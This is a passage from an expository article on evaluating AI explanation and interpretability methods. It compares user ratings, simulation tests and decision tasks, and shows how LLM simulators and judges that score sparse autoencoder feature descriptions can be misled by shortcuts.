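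The equal satisfaction is less of a problem than it seems, because two of the three statements behind that score are about enjoying the agent, and people can enjoy an agent that teaches them nothing. The statements about help were more relevant, covering, for instance, whether the explanations gave insight for later cases. The informative group's average on these was about 0.3 standard deviations higher (p = .09), and a larger study might confirm the difference. But an evaluator with only these questionnaires would have found no significant difference between explanations that taught people something and explanations that did not.

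People's ratings were more closely related to their own results. Those who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice (r = −0.39 between error and rating) and found the explanations more helpful (r = −0.32). They saw their errors and bonuses during the test, before the questionnaire, so they may have concluded from a good result that the practice was good. Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07).

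Other experiments with empty explanations have had mixed results. Shymanski and colleagues describe one by Eiband and colleagues, in which empty explanations raised trust in a system that recommends healthy choices, as real ones did. In another, by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw meaningful heat maps differed in confidence from people who saw meaningless ones. In the Social Security study, people with empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice than people with none. Empty explanations evidently don't always please people, but an evaluator can't rely on ratings to detect them.

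### Feeling clear without understanding

Ratings fail partly because people seldom check their understanding before they rate it. In an experiment with zippers and can openers, Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they could explain a mechanism in much more detail than they can. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone who has used zippers all her life knows what they do and easily mistakes this for knowing how they work.

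A person who has seen which three words mattered in one film review may feel that she knows how the classifier treats reviews in general. In a 2021 experiment by Chromik and colleagues, which Shymanski and colleagues summarize, people who saw explanations of individual predictions overestimated how well they understood the model, especially if they were not experts. Participants rated their understanding lower after taking a test of it.

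People's ratings of their own understanding depend on when the evaluator asks for them. If users of one method give their ratings before a test and users of another give theirs after it, the second method may look worse only because its users have discovered what they don't know. Asking both before and after the test is more informative because a large fall suggests that the first rating was inflated, although a very hard test could also discourage people who understand the model fairly well.

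The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has argued that the feeling of clarity can be exploited. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people take it as a sign that they can stop asking questions. This works as long as the feeling usually comes with understanding. But anyone who can produce the feeling without understanding can get people to stop asking questions before they notice what is wrong.

Lipton's warning about tuning explanations to please people applies here, because confident wording and leaving out awkward exceptions can make a text feel clear. In the Social Security study, people who gave higher ratings did tend to perform better. But a developer needs to know which explanations are better, and the ratings did not clearly show that.

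### Ratings of text written by a language model

Language models can produce fluent explanations of almost anything, so it matters whether people's ratings reflect an explanation's substance or only its fluency. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven visual explanations of machine-learning models, including a heat map that marked a suspected defect on a circuit board. Each person saw all seven visuals in two rounds, once without text and once with text about them by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The order of the rounds was randomized. After each visual, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the machine-learning model works and that they trusted its prediction.

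The texts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points, to 3.96, and perceived trust by 0.26 points, to 4.01. Both gains were statistically significant (p < .001). Only 75 of the 128 people passed all the attention and honesty checks, but the gains among those 75 were about the same (0.38 and 0.28). A smaller run in 2025, with 63 other people and texts by the older model GPT-4o, produced gains of 0.43 and 0.30. The effect on ratings therefore seems reliable.

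We don't know whether anyone understood the models better, because nobody had to predict an output, find an error or answer a question about a visual. The texts may have corrected misreadings or only sounded competent. Truss and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for systems used where mistakes have serious consequences. It would also have helped to include a group that read uninformative texts of the same length. If that group's ratings had risen just as much, the content of the real texts would be unlikely to explain the increase.

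Some details of the experiment make the second possibility hard to dismiss. People spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, a difference that could be due to chance. The text may have saved them time puzzling over the visual, but they may also have barely read it. The gains were largest among people who rarely used tools for explaining AI, who were probably also the least able to notice a mistake in the text.

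The rise in trust is even harder to interpret. People read in the text about the circuit board that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the system whether or not they understand it. Truss and colleagues had instructed the language model to include such figures where it could. They also did not compare good models with bad ones, so the experiment can't show whether the additional trust was deserved.

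Truss and colleagues suggest that the texts increased trust by increasing perceived understanding. People who reported larger gains in understanding also tended to report larger gains in trust, and in a statistical model, the gain in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the gain in trust. But each person gave both ratings for the same visual, so a generally good impression of the text could have raised both. Because the experiment varied only the text, it also can't show whether perceived understanding increased trust or trust increased perceived understanding.

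The ratings also reflect how generously people tend to rate. People who called the texts helpful tended to report better understanding overall (r = 0.32), but their understanding ratings did not rise more than other people's when the text appeared (r = −0.01). Some of them may rate everything generously. Cronbach's alpha cannot detect this, because people who rate everything generously are consistent in their ratings. Alpha for perceived understanding was 0.81 across the seven visuals, so people who gave one visual a high rating tended to give the others high ratings too, although the visuals explained very different models. Truss and colleagues largely avoided this problem by having the same people rate the visuals with and without text. An evaluator who assigns each method to a different group needs enough people in each group for generous and harsh raters to balance out.

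## Checking whether the measures agree

Questionnaires are much cheaper than simulation tests, so an evaluator would prefer to use them if both gave the same results. To check, she first gives both to the same people and sees whether those who feel able to predict the model are the ones who predict it well. With separate groups, she couldn't tell whether the confident people were also the accurate ones. Second, she varies the explanation and the system separately and sees whether the two scores change together.

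### Convergent and discriminant validity

To check whether measures agree, psychologists use a method from Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). The researcher measures several qualities, each with several methods, and puts all the correlations in one table. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with a different method of measuring the same quality. It has discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of other qualities.

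In this invented example, people rate how predictable a model is and how much they trust it. They also predict its outputs in a test and choose whether to let it answer for them when a bonus is at stake.

| | Predictability, rated | Predictability, tested | Trust, rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability, tested | **0.60** | | |
| Trust, rated | 0.35 | 0.15 | |
| Trust, shown in choices | 0.15 | 0.30 | **0.55** |

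The values in bold compare two methods of measuring the same quality. They are high, which is evidence of convergent validity, and higher than all the others, which is evidence of discriminant validity. The highest of the other values is usually the correlation between two questionnaires, here 0.35, because generous raters raise it even when the questionnaires ask about unrelated things. If it were above 0.60, the ratings of predictability would correlate more strongly with a questionnaire about a different quality than with a test of predictability.

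### A questionnaire about predictability

Schuff, Adel and Vu carried out both steps in *Perceived System Predictability* (July 2026). In earlier experiments, such as Hase and Bansal's, people's ratings of explanations did not show who could predict a model. People may be bad at judging their own ability, or the questionnaires may have measured something else. Schuff and colleagues therefore wrote a questionnaire about perceived predictability, which is how well users feel they can tell in advance what a system will do. Its scores should be more likely to match the results of a simulation test than ratings of satisfaction or trust are.

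The questionnaire began with 60 statements, which were cut to twelve with the help of six experts and 25 crowdworkers, who explained in their own words what each statement meant. Then 200 people rated the twelve after seeing an invented system that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B, and six statements were kept. People rate each from 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

| What the pair covers | Statements |
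|---|---|
| Predictability overall | "I can tell which responses the system will likely give"; "The system behaves in a predictable manner" |
| Having seen enough of the system | "Based on past system responses, I know the responses the system will likely give […]"; "I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves" |
| Consistency of the system | "There is a consistent pattern […]"; "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions" |

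The last statement is about reasons, so it is closer to perceived understanding than to prediction. All six statements are worded favourably, so a habit of agreeing with statements raises the score, as it does on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. But scores also reflected real differences between systems. People rated a consistent version of the shape sorter 2.0 points higher than a very random one.

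The main experiment used a classifier that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It has a positive or negative score for every word, adds up the scores, and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. It handles negation badly, so it labelled "I don't like it!" positive and "Not bad!" negative.

Schuff and colleagues assigned 200 people to eight groups of 25. The first group saw the classifier's outputs with no explanation, the second also saw a heatmap that coloured the important words, and the third saw the outputs with a bar chart of the same word scores. Another three groups saw the same material and could also type in their own sentences to see what the classifier did. The last two groups saw no explanations, and their classifier added random noise to each word's score, at a medium level for one group and a high level for the other.

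Everyone studied 20 short reviews with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its output for 20 new ones. Without noise, the classifier was wrong on half of the reviews in each set, so someone who ignored it and judged every review correctly would have scored 50%, no better than guessing. Afterwards, people filled in the predictability scale and three other questionnaires. These measured trust, how transparent, understandable and predictable people found the system (SIPA), and how much they enjoy effortful thinking (need for cognition).

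### Feeling able to predict and being able to

These are the correlations with perceived predictability across all 200 people:

| Other measure | Source | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SIPA | Questionnaire | 0.856 |
| Trust | Questionnaire | 0.558 |
| Need for cognition | Questionnaire | 0.248 |
| Time spent on the predictions | Clock | 0.109 |
| Correct predictions | Test | 0.050 |

The correlation between how predictable people found the classifier and how often they predicted it correctly is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.478). With 200 people, its margin of error runs from about −0.09 to 0.19. Even at 0.19, one score would account for less than 4% of the variation in the other, so an evaluator would learn almost nothing about how well someone could predict the classifier from how predictable that person found it.

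By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this is a clear failure of convergent validity. Perceived predictability was much more closely related to trust, a different quality, than to a test of people's actual ability to predict the classifier. It was even more closely related to how much people enjoy thinking, which has nothing to do with this classifier. One reason may be that people's rating habits affect all the questionnaires. Another may be that the correlation with the test combines all eight groups. Noise made the classifier harder to predict, and if people didn't notice, that would have weakened the correlation.

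Random errors in the scores also weaken correlations. To estimate what a correlation would be without them, researchers divide it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

The predictability scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.874. If the prediction test's reliability were only 0.5, correcting for unreliability would raise the correlation from 0.050 to 0.050/√(0.874 × 0.5) = 0.08. Unreliable scores therefore can't explain much of the disagreement.

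The same correction raises a problem for the scale's discriminant validity. SIPA had an alpha of 0.852, so its corrected correlation with perceived predictability is 0.856/√(0.874 × 0.852) = 0.99. On this estimate, the two questionnaires ranked people almost identically apart from random error. Schuff and colleagues consider them distinct, partly because 0.856 is lower than the 0.889 average correlation among the three pairs of statements in their own scale. But the 0.889 comes from the experiment with shapes, where answers were more consistent. In the restaurant experiment, the pairs had reliabilities of about 0.7, so the correlations among them were probably no higher than that. The new scale may still be useful because it is short and focused, but these data don't show that it measures something SIPA misses.

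### Changing the explanation and the system

In the second step, the two scores responded to different changes:

| Change | Perceived predictability | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap instead of bar chart | 0.30 points higher (p = 0.010) | About 1 percentage point higher, not significant |
| Random noise in the classifier | No clear change (p = 0.67) | About 15 to 17 percentage points lower (p < 0.001) |

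A developer who relied on the questionnaire would choose the heatmap over the bar chart, although both show the same word scores and people predicted the classifier about equally well with either. She would also not notice that her classifier had become much less predictable.

The evidence is stronger for some cells than for others. With groups of 25, an explanation could have helped people predict the classifier without the experiment detecting it. The estimated gain from heatmaps over no explanation is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. Of the people who had the interactive version, 21.3% never typed in a sentence. The analysis counts them as non-interactive, so these comparisons depend on what people chose to do as well as on random assignment.

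A bigger problem is that the statistical model for perceived predictability holds SIPA and trust fixed. If heatmaps made the classifier seem clearer in every way, both SIPA and perceived predictability would rise, but the model would attribute most of the rise in perceived predictability to SIPA and little to the heatmaps. If noise lowered both scores, the model could likewise show no effect of noise. Comparing the plain averages of the randomly assigned groups would avoid this. The results for correct predictions are less vulnerable, since noise had a large effect even with the questionnaire scores held fixed.

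If people really did overlook the noise, Schuff and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Everyone can tell whether a restaurant review is favourable, so people may mistake this for knowing what the classifier will do. With coloured shapes, they had no opinion about the right answer and had to look at the system's behaviour, and their ratings did change with randomness. The noise was also easy to miss in the reviews because people could only catch the classifier contradicting itself on repeated sentences, and few sentences were repeated.

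The trust results differed from those for both scores. Heatmaps were associated with lower trust than bar charts (p = 0.005) after controlling for perceived predictability, even though people who found the classifier predictable generally trusted it more. A correlation of 0.558 between two questionnaires therefore doesn't guarantee that the same explanation will score highest on both.

### A link that appears when trust is held fixed

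Schuff and colleagues also modelled correct predictions using all the other measures together. In this model, the number of correct predictions did rise with perceived predictability (p = 0.01). It also rose with time spent (p = 0.02) but fell with trust (p < 0.01).

This seems to contradict the correlation of 0.050, but both can be true. Invented numbers show how:

| | Perceived predictability low | Perceived predictability high |
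|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 75 people, 60% correct | 25 people, 65% correct |
| High trust | 25 people, 50% correct | 75 people, 55% correct |
| Everyone | 57.5% correct | 57.5% correct |

Among people with the same level of trust, those who find the classifier more predictable are 5 points more accurate. But most people who find it more predictable also have high trust, and people with high trust are 10 points less accurate. In the whole group, the two differences cancel out.

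The link between trust and poor prediction makes sense for this classifier, which was right only half the time. Someone who trusted it would have predicted the correct label for every review, and so would have predicted only half of its outputs correctly. Someone who had learned its habits would have known that it was often wrong, and so had good reason not to trust it. But if a classifier is right 95% of the time, a trusting person would predict 95% of its outputs correctly, so the link may be specific to systems that make many mistakes.

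This also suggests that ratings of predictability and trust are more informative together than separately. A person who finds the classifier predictable but doesn't trust it has probably noticed that it makes predictable mistakes. An evaluator with both ratings might therefore guess slightly better who can predict the classifier, though the improvement was moderate and she would need to confirm it on new people.

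Schuff and colleagues emphasize that perceived predictability predicts correctness but that correctness does not predict perceived predictability (p = 0.14). This difference comes from the flexible curves that the two models fit. Both models contain the same variables, and if all the relationships were straight lines, the two tests would give exactly the same p-value. The difference therefore doesn't show which score influences the other. The results don't establish a one-way relationship, or that feeling able to predict a system makes people better at predicting it.

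### Earlier experiments with decisions

The 2026 experiment tested predictions, but most people use a model to make decisions. Two earlier teams found that neither ratings nor simulation tests reliably indicated how well people decide.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either photographs of four similar meals or a list of ingredients it had recognized. In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision, as in a simulation test. In another, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation, and judged the fat content themselves.

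| | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| **Deciding with the AI** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |

People preferred explanations that showed similar meals when they had to predict the AI's output, and explanations that listed ingredients when they had to make the decision themselves. In the decision task, however, they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the explanation they trusted less. They rated their understanding about equally with both explanations, so those ratings would not have revealed this difference either.

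The simulation test failed here too, giving both explanations the same score and missing the difference of 15 percentage points that mattered most for decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a simulation test forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it and follow the recommendation. In a follow-up, they asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding. Eight preferred the similar meals, as in the simulation test, perhaps because talking made them pay attention to the explanations.

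The differences in trust are small, and the two experiments differed in more than the task, since only people in the first one knew the true fat content. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. An evaluator who wants to know how an explanation affects decisions should therefore test it on decisions.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on a similar question. In them, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and people either saw its formula or didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model differed.

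In the first experiment, people who saw a two-feature model with its formula were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict. They reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but followed its predictions no more closely. Following them more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the people who adjusted its prices. In the second experiment, which used lower prices, the difference in confidence disappeared.

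Seeing the formula could also do harm. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this rule corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though seeing it should have made the mistake easier to spot.

The third experiment asked people for their own price before they saw the model's. This allowed Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate *u*₁ towards the model's prediction *m* when they give their final estimate *u*₂:

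$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of 0.5. The simple, visible model again had no clear advantage over the complex, hidden one (p = 0.205). But this time, people who saw the formula corrected the apartment's inflated price as well as the others did. In the fourth experiment, people who saw the formula again corrected it less, unless a message warned them about the unusual number of bathrooms.

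Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment, and that giving their own price first, or reading a warning, made them look at it again. Whatever the reason, people who could predict the model's output did not necessarily rely on it appropriately. A good score on a simulation test would not have revealed that people failed to follow good predictions or that they failed to reject a bad one.

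### Explanations and trust across 90 studies

The result of a single experiment may depend on its task, so it helps to look at many together. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a weak but real correlation between explainability and trust, averaging 0.196 with a margin of error from 0.174 to 0.218. (Elsewhere they give 0.194 and a slightly narrower range.) Squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

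The studies behind the average also differ widely. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78.3%, meaning that about 78% of the variation in the studies' results comes from real differences between them and the rest from chance. The variance of the true correlations, tau², is 0.009, so their standard deviation is about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, most of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.37. Explanations may therefore be almost unrelated to trust in some settings and matter a fair amount in others, so a developer can't use the average to predict what will happen with her own system.

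Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and thirty with methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis don't report separate correlations for the two groups, and it is unclear how interview results could be converted into correlations comparable to those from questionnaires. The average therefore describes mostly what people say about their trust. It can't show whether explanations lead people to rely on a system, or whether the systems in these studies deserved more trust.

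### What each kind of measure misses

A classroom experiment shows that one kind of measure can mislead badly. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 149 physics students at Harvard to two groups, each of which had one lecture class and one active class. In the lecture class, the instructor explained how to solve each problem. In the active class, students first tried to solve it in small groups and then heard the same solution. The handouts were identical.

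After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test. In the active version, they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. In interviews, 15 of 17 students described the active classes as disjointed, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. They seem to have taken the effort of solving problems as a sign that they weren't learning. Their ratings of their learning also depended strongly on how effective they found the instructor, which they judged mainly by whether the explanations were clear, organized and smooth.

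A university that used only these ratings would have chosen the lectures, and its students would have learned less. If it had used only the test scores, it would have chosen the active classes without knowing that students felt they were doing badly. Deslauriers and colleagues cite a survey in which a third of instructors who tried active teaching went back to lectures, many because students complained. In a later course, the instructor addressed this problem, which test scores alone would not have revealed, by beginning with a 20-minute talk about why effort can feel like failure. At the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their opinion of active learning had improved.

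*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* also reports lower ratings in active classes, where 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lectures. But the mismatch doesn't occur everywhere. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they learned more in the active sessions, possibly because more advanced students are better at judging their own learning. This fits the physics experiment, where students who knew more physics beforehand gave ratings that matched their test results better. If the same is true of AI explanations, an engineer's ratings may be more reliable than a newcomer's.

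Behavioural measures miss people's reasons for adopting or rejecting a tool. In most experiments, participants have to use whatever the researchers give them, so their accuracy doesn't show whether they would choose it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not measure adoption, but they point out that people may be more willing to adopt simple models. All their models improved people's price estimates for ordinary apartments by similar amounts, so wider adoption would be a benefit that the accuracy scores don't include. Policymakers may also reject a hidden model for use in court, however well judges perform with it, because they can't check whether it takes race into account.

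People's preferences don't always follow performance, so evaluators can learn them only by asking. *Perceived System Predictability* describes an experiment by MacLean and colleagues in which people preferred a slower way of entering data, as long as it was no more than 20% slower. A score based on speed would have favoured the method they liked less. In interviews for the predictability scale, one crowdworker wanted AI to be "just unpredictable enough", so a low predictability rating isn't always a complaint.

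Ratings do not detect false confidence. People who wrongly believe they can predict a classifier give the same high ratings as people who can, and empty explanations can be as satisfying as informative ones. In the experiment with meals, an evaluator who asked people which AI they trusted would have chosen the one whose mistakes they caught less often. To discover this, she would have had to include cases in which the AI was wrong and check what people did.

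## Replacing human participants with automated scores

Experiments with people are expensive and hard to scale up or reproduce, as Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) note in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. A developer who changes an interpretability method several times a day can't recruit new participants for every version, so she would rather run a program that scores each one within minutes.

The number of things to explain has also grown, because researchers now split a language model's internal activity into as many as a million features, each of which needs its own explanation. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) paid about 440 people $2.95 each and collected more than 15,000 responses about such features in vision models, at roughly nine cents a response. At that rate, one response for each of a million features would cost almost $90,000. In *C²R*, Jin,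 Wang and colleagues (2026) automatically scored a sample of 128 features in about ten minutes.

### Hiding parts of the input

If an interpretability method has found the pixels that matter to an image classifier, the classifier should still give the right answer when given only those pixels. A perturbation test checks this. The method gives every pixel an importance score. A program then hides all but the highest-scoring pixels, feeds the masked image to the classifier and records whether the answer is correct. It repeats this for many images and several mask sizes. The method whose masks preserve the most accuracy scores best.

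Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, ran this test and also showed the masked images to people. On each image, 62 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether a face was angry or happy, or answered "I don't know". They saw ten faces with masks from three methods:

- **Gradient** measures how much the classifier's output changes when a pixel changes slightly.
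- **Layerwise relevance propagation** starts from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer, working backwards until it reaches the pixels.
- **Guided backpropagation** calculates a gradient but drops negative signals on the way back.

For each face and method, workers saw an increasing share of the pixels, from 5% to 60% in ten steps, so everyone judged 300 images. They were clearly most accurate with guided backpropagation, followed by layerwise relevance propagation and then the plain gradient. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. At 60%, everyone recognized the emotion. The classifier's accuracy on the masked images gave no stable ranking. At most mask sizes the methods did not differ significantly, and the plain gradient sometimes came first.

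Biessmann and Refiano conclude that scores computed without people don't represent what is useful to people. But their experiment is weak evidence for a general claim, because the classifier was so poor. A longer version of the study gives its average recall as 0.59 on 114 angry and happy faces, which means that it classified about 59% of them correctly. Since 69 of the faces were happy, a program that always answered "happy" would have been right 61% of the time. When a classifier's accuracy starts this close to chance, a further drop reveals little about the mask that caused it. The automated ranking also used a single prediction for each masked image, while the human ranking averaged the answers of 62 people.

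Even with a better classifier, the two rankings could reasonably differ, because the workers named the emotion in the face and did not try to predict the classifier's answer. A mask that leaves a clear outline of a smile helps them even if the classifier was relying on the forehead. The perturbation test is better at showing whether a method found the pixels that the classifier uses, but it can't show what people will do with them. For example, when the classifier was wrong, workers tended to give the same wrong answer more often with guided backpropagation than with the other methods. Only a test with people could have revealed this, though part of the difference may be because they chose "I don't know" less often.

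### Language models that predict the studied model

A language model, called the simulator, can also take the participant's place in a simulation test. It gets a description of the task, some examples with the studied model's outputs, and explanations of those outputs. As in tests with people, the evaluator compares the simulator's predictions for new inputs with and without the explanations.

Poché and colleagues found that simulators can do well on this test while hardly using the explanations. They tested four language models as simulators and three kinds of explanation: lists of important words, written justifications, and groups of words that describe patterns inside the classifier. The classifier had misclassified half of the test inputs. With three of the simulators, explanations raised accuracy only slightly, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse pattern. The choice of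 simulator could therefore change an evaluator's conclusion.

The simulators that scored above 70% when given only the task and the class names must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, apparently because they solved the task themselves and made the same errors. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

The content of an explanation can have little effect on the automated score. In one comparison, a classifier had to tell biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method described its pattern for dentists with words such as "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", and another with "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods scored 0.712, although a person would probably find the second list much more helpful.

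Evaluators can stop simulators from solving the task directly by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". But then an explanation can score well just by revealing which label stands for which class. To show this, Poché and colleagues invented a method that explains each output by naming the predicted class, so that "Class_0" comes with the explanation "surgeon". That explanation doesn't show how the classifier recognizes surgeons, yet the method scored higher than every real method they compared it with.

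These results don't rule out simulators. Those tested had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so stronger models may make better use of explanations. Explanations also helped more on a harder task with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators, difficult or new tasks, and more cases where the studied model is wrong. They also recommend including the method that only names the class, since an explanation method that can't beat it may be succeeding through leakage.

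### Descriptions of internal features

Other automated scores measure how well people or programs can describe what happens inside a model. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each number is hard to interpret because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert the list into a much longer one that is nearly all zeros but still contains enough information to rebuild the original. Each entry in the longer list is called a feature, and a feature fires when its value is not zero.

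The autoencoders that Jin and colleagues trained have 65,536 features, about 28 times as many as there are numbers in the original list. One feature fires on words such as "round", "circular" and "cylindrical". They score such features as follows:

1. A program collects 15 short texts on which the feature fires and marks the words that trigger it.
2. A language model reads them and writes a description of at most 30 words.
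3. Another language model, the judge, reads the description and 15 new texts, and picks out the texts on which it expects the feature to fire.
4. The score is the proportion of correct judgements.

The description of the feature above mentions "round or circular shapes". Five of the 15 new texts describe something round, such as a crater or flying discs. Another mentions the eleventh round of a racing series. A judge who takes the description literally will reject the racing text, and will lose a point if the feature responds to the word "round" in any sense.

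To check whether the judge, GPT-5-mini, could replace people, Jin and colleagues had three people write their own descriptions of 30 features and make the same predictions, 450 per person. Their predictions matched the judge's 97.3% of the time. The correlations between the three people's feature scores and the judge's ranged from 0.63 to 0.86, with an average of 0.74.

The 97.3% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people expected a feature to fire. Suppose a person and the judge each pick out 45 of the 450 texts:

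| | Judge expects it to fire | Judge doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Person expects it to fire** | 39 | 6 |
| **Person doesn't** | 6 | 399 |

They agree on 438 texts, or 97.3%. But a useless judge that never picked any text would still agree with this person on 405 texts, or 90%. If the person had picked only 12 texts, the useless judge would reach 97.3% as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that one would expect if the two sets of answers were unrelated:

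$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

In the table, *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.973 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.85. If people picked a third of the texts, as the example with round shapes suggests, kappa would be 0.94. Jin and colleagues don't report the number, but agreement is probably much better than chance.

The correlation of 0.74 matters more for comparing individual features. Because it was measured on 30 features, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.87. The scores are also close to the maximum, averaging about 92% for most of the autoencoders, and a single different judgement moves a feature's score by almost seven points. The judge can therefore replace people more safely for estimating the average score of many features than for deciding which of two features has the better description. The averages were fairly robust to the choice of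 judge. When Jin and colleagues switched to the larger model GPT-5, five types of autoencoder kept the same order, although the top three were less than one percentage point apart with either judge.

### How high feature scores can mislead

A judge's accuracy is evidence for a description only if the judge would be less accurate without it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested this on stored results from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their scores. The results came from fuzzing, a test in which the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. If the feature fires on a text, the marks show where it fires strongly. Otherwise, a program places them at random.

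The program also placed more marks on the texts where the feature didn't fire, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 on the texts where it did. Chen wrote a rule that only counts the marks, without reading the description or the text. Across 500 features of the language model GPT-2 small, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had served as judges reached 0.838. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on texts where the feature fires and on texts where it doesn't. A typical run had 20 texts where the feature fired and 5 where it didn't, so always answering "yes" would give an ordinary accuracy of 0.8 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

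Chen had to give this rule the number of marks the program used on texts where the feature didn't fire. Another rule used only the marks and still outscored the judges on 500 further features, by 0.902 to 0.844. On a smaller set of results for the model Gemma, it had no clear advantage over them.

A score of 0.84 therefore doesn't show that a description is any good, since a program can score higher without the description. The judges may not have used this shortcut, though. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the accuracy of one judge, Llama-3.1-70B, changed by only 0.001. Chen also did not find that the shortcut had made published rankings wrong. Jin and colleagues' procedure avoids this particular problem because it gives the judge texts without marks.

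Evaluators can guard against such shortcuts by reporting the best score a rule can achieve without the description, and by swapping in the description of a different feature. Chen tried the swap with a commercial model called Jev, which estimated how strongly a feature fired on each token. On texts without the shortcut, Jev's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.331 with the right description and 0.013 with a wrong one. The difference shows that Jev was using the description, even though its score was modest.

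**Features that miss similar texts.** A description can fit every text on which a feature fires and also many on which it doesn't. Judges may not notice this if the other test texts are unrelated passages, as most were in the example with round shapes. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such cases by giving a language model 15 texts on which a feature fired and asking it to write ten similar ones. They define the feature's sensitivity as the proportion of the new texts on which it fires.

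Of 1,347 features with automated scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the new texts were bad imitations, people compared some of them with the originals without knowing where they came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to trigger a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that had triggered it.

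About 6% of high-scoring features is a small share, but it could matter to someone who relies on one of them. Suppose an engineer monitors a feature described as "harmful requests". If the feature has low sensitivity, it will miss many harmful requests, and the engineer can't tell this from its high score. The true share may be larger, because Tian and colleagues left out features that were rare or often failed to fire on shortened texts, and this probably favoured simple features.

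**Features can be easy to describe but hard to use.** Researchers also use features to steer a language model. To make it write about cake, they strengthen the feature for cake while it generates text. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with higher interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. Another language model rated the steered texts on whether they included the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

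Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is based on every possible pair of autoencoders. A pair agrees if the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score also steers better:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs that agree}-\text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

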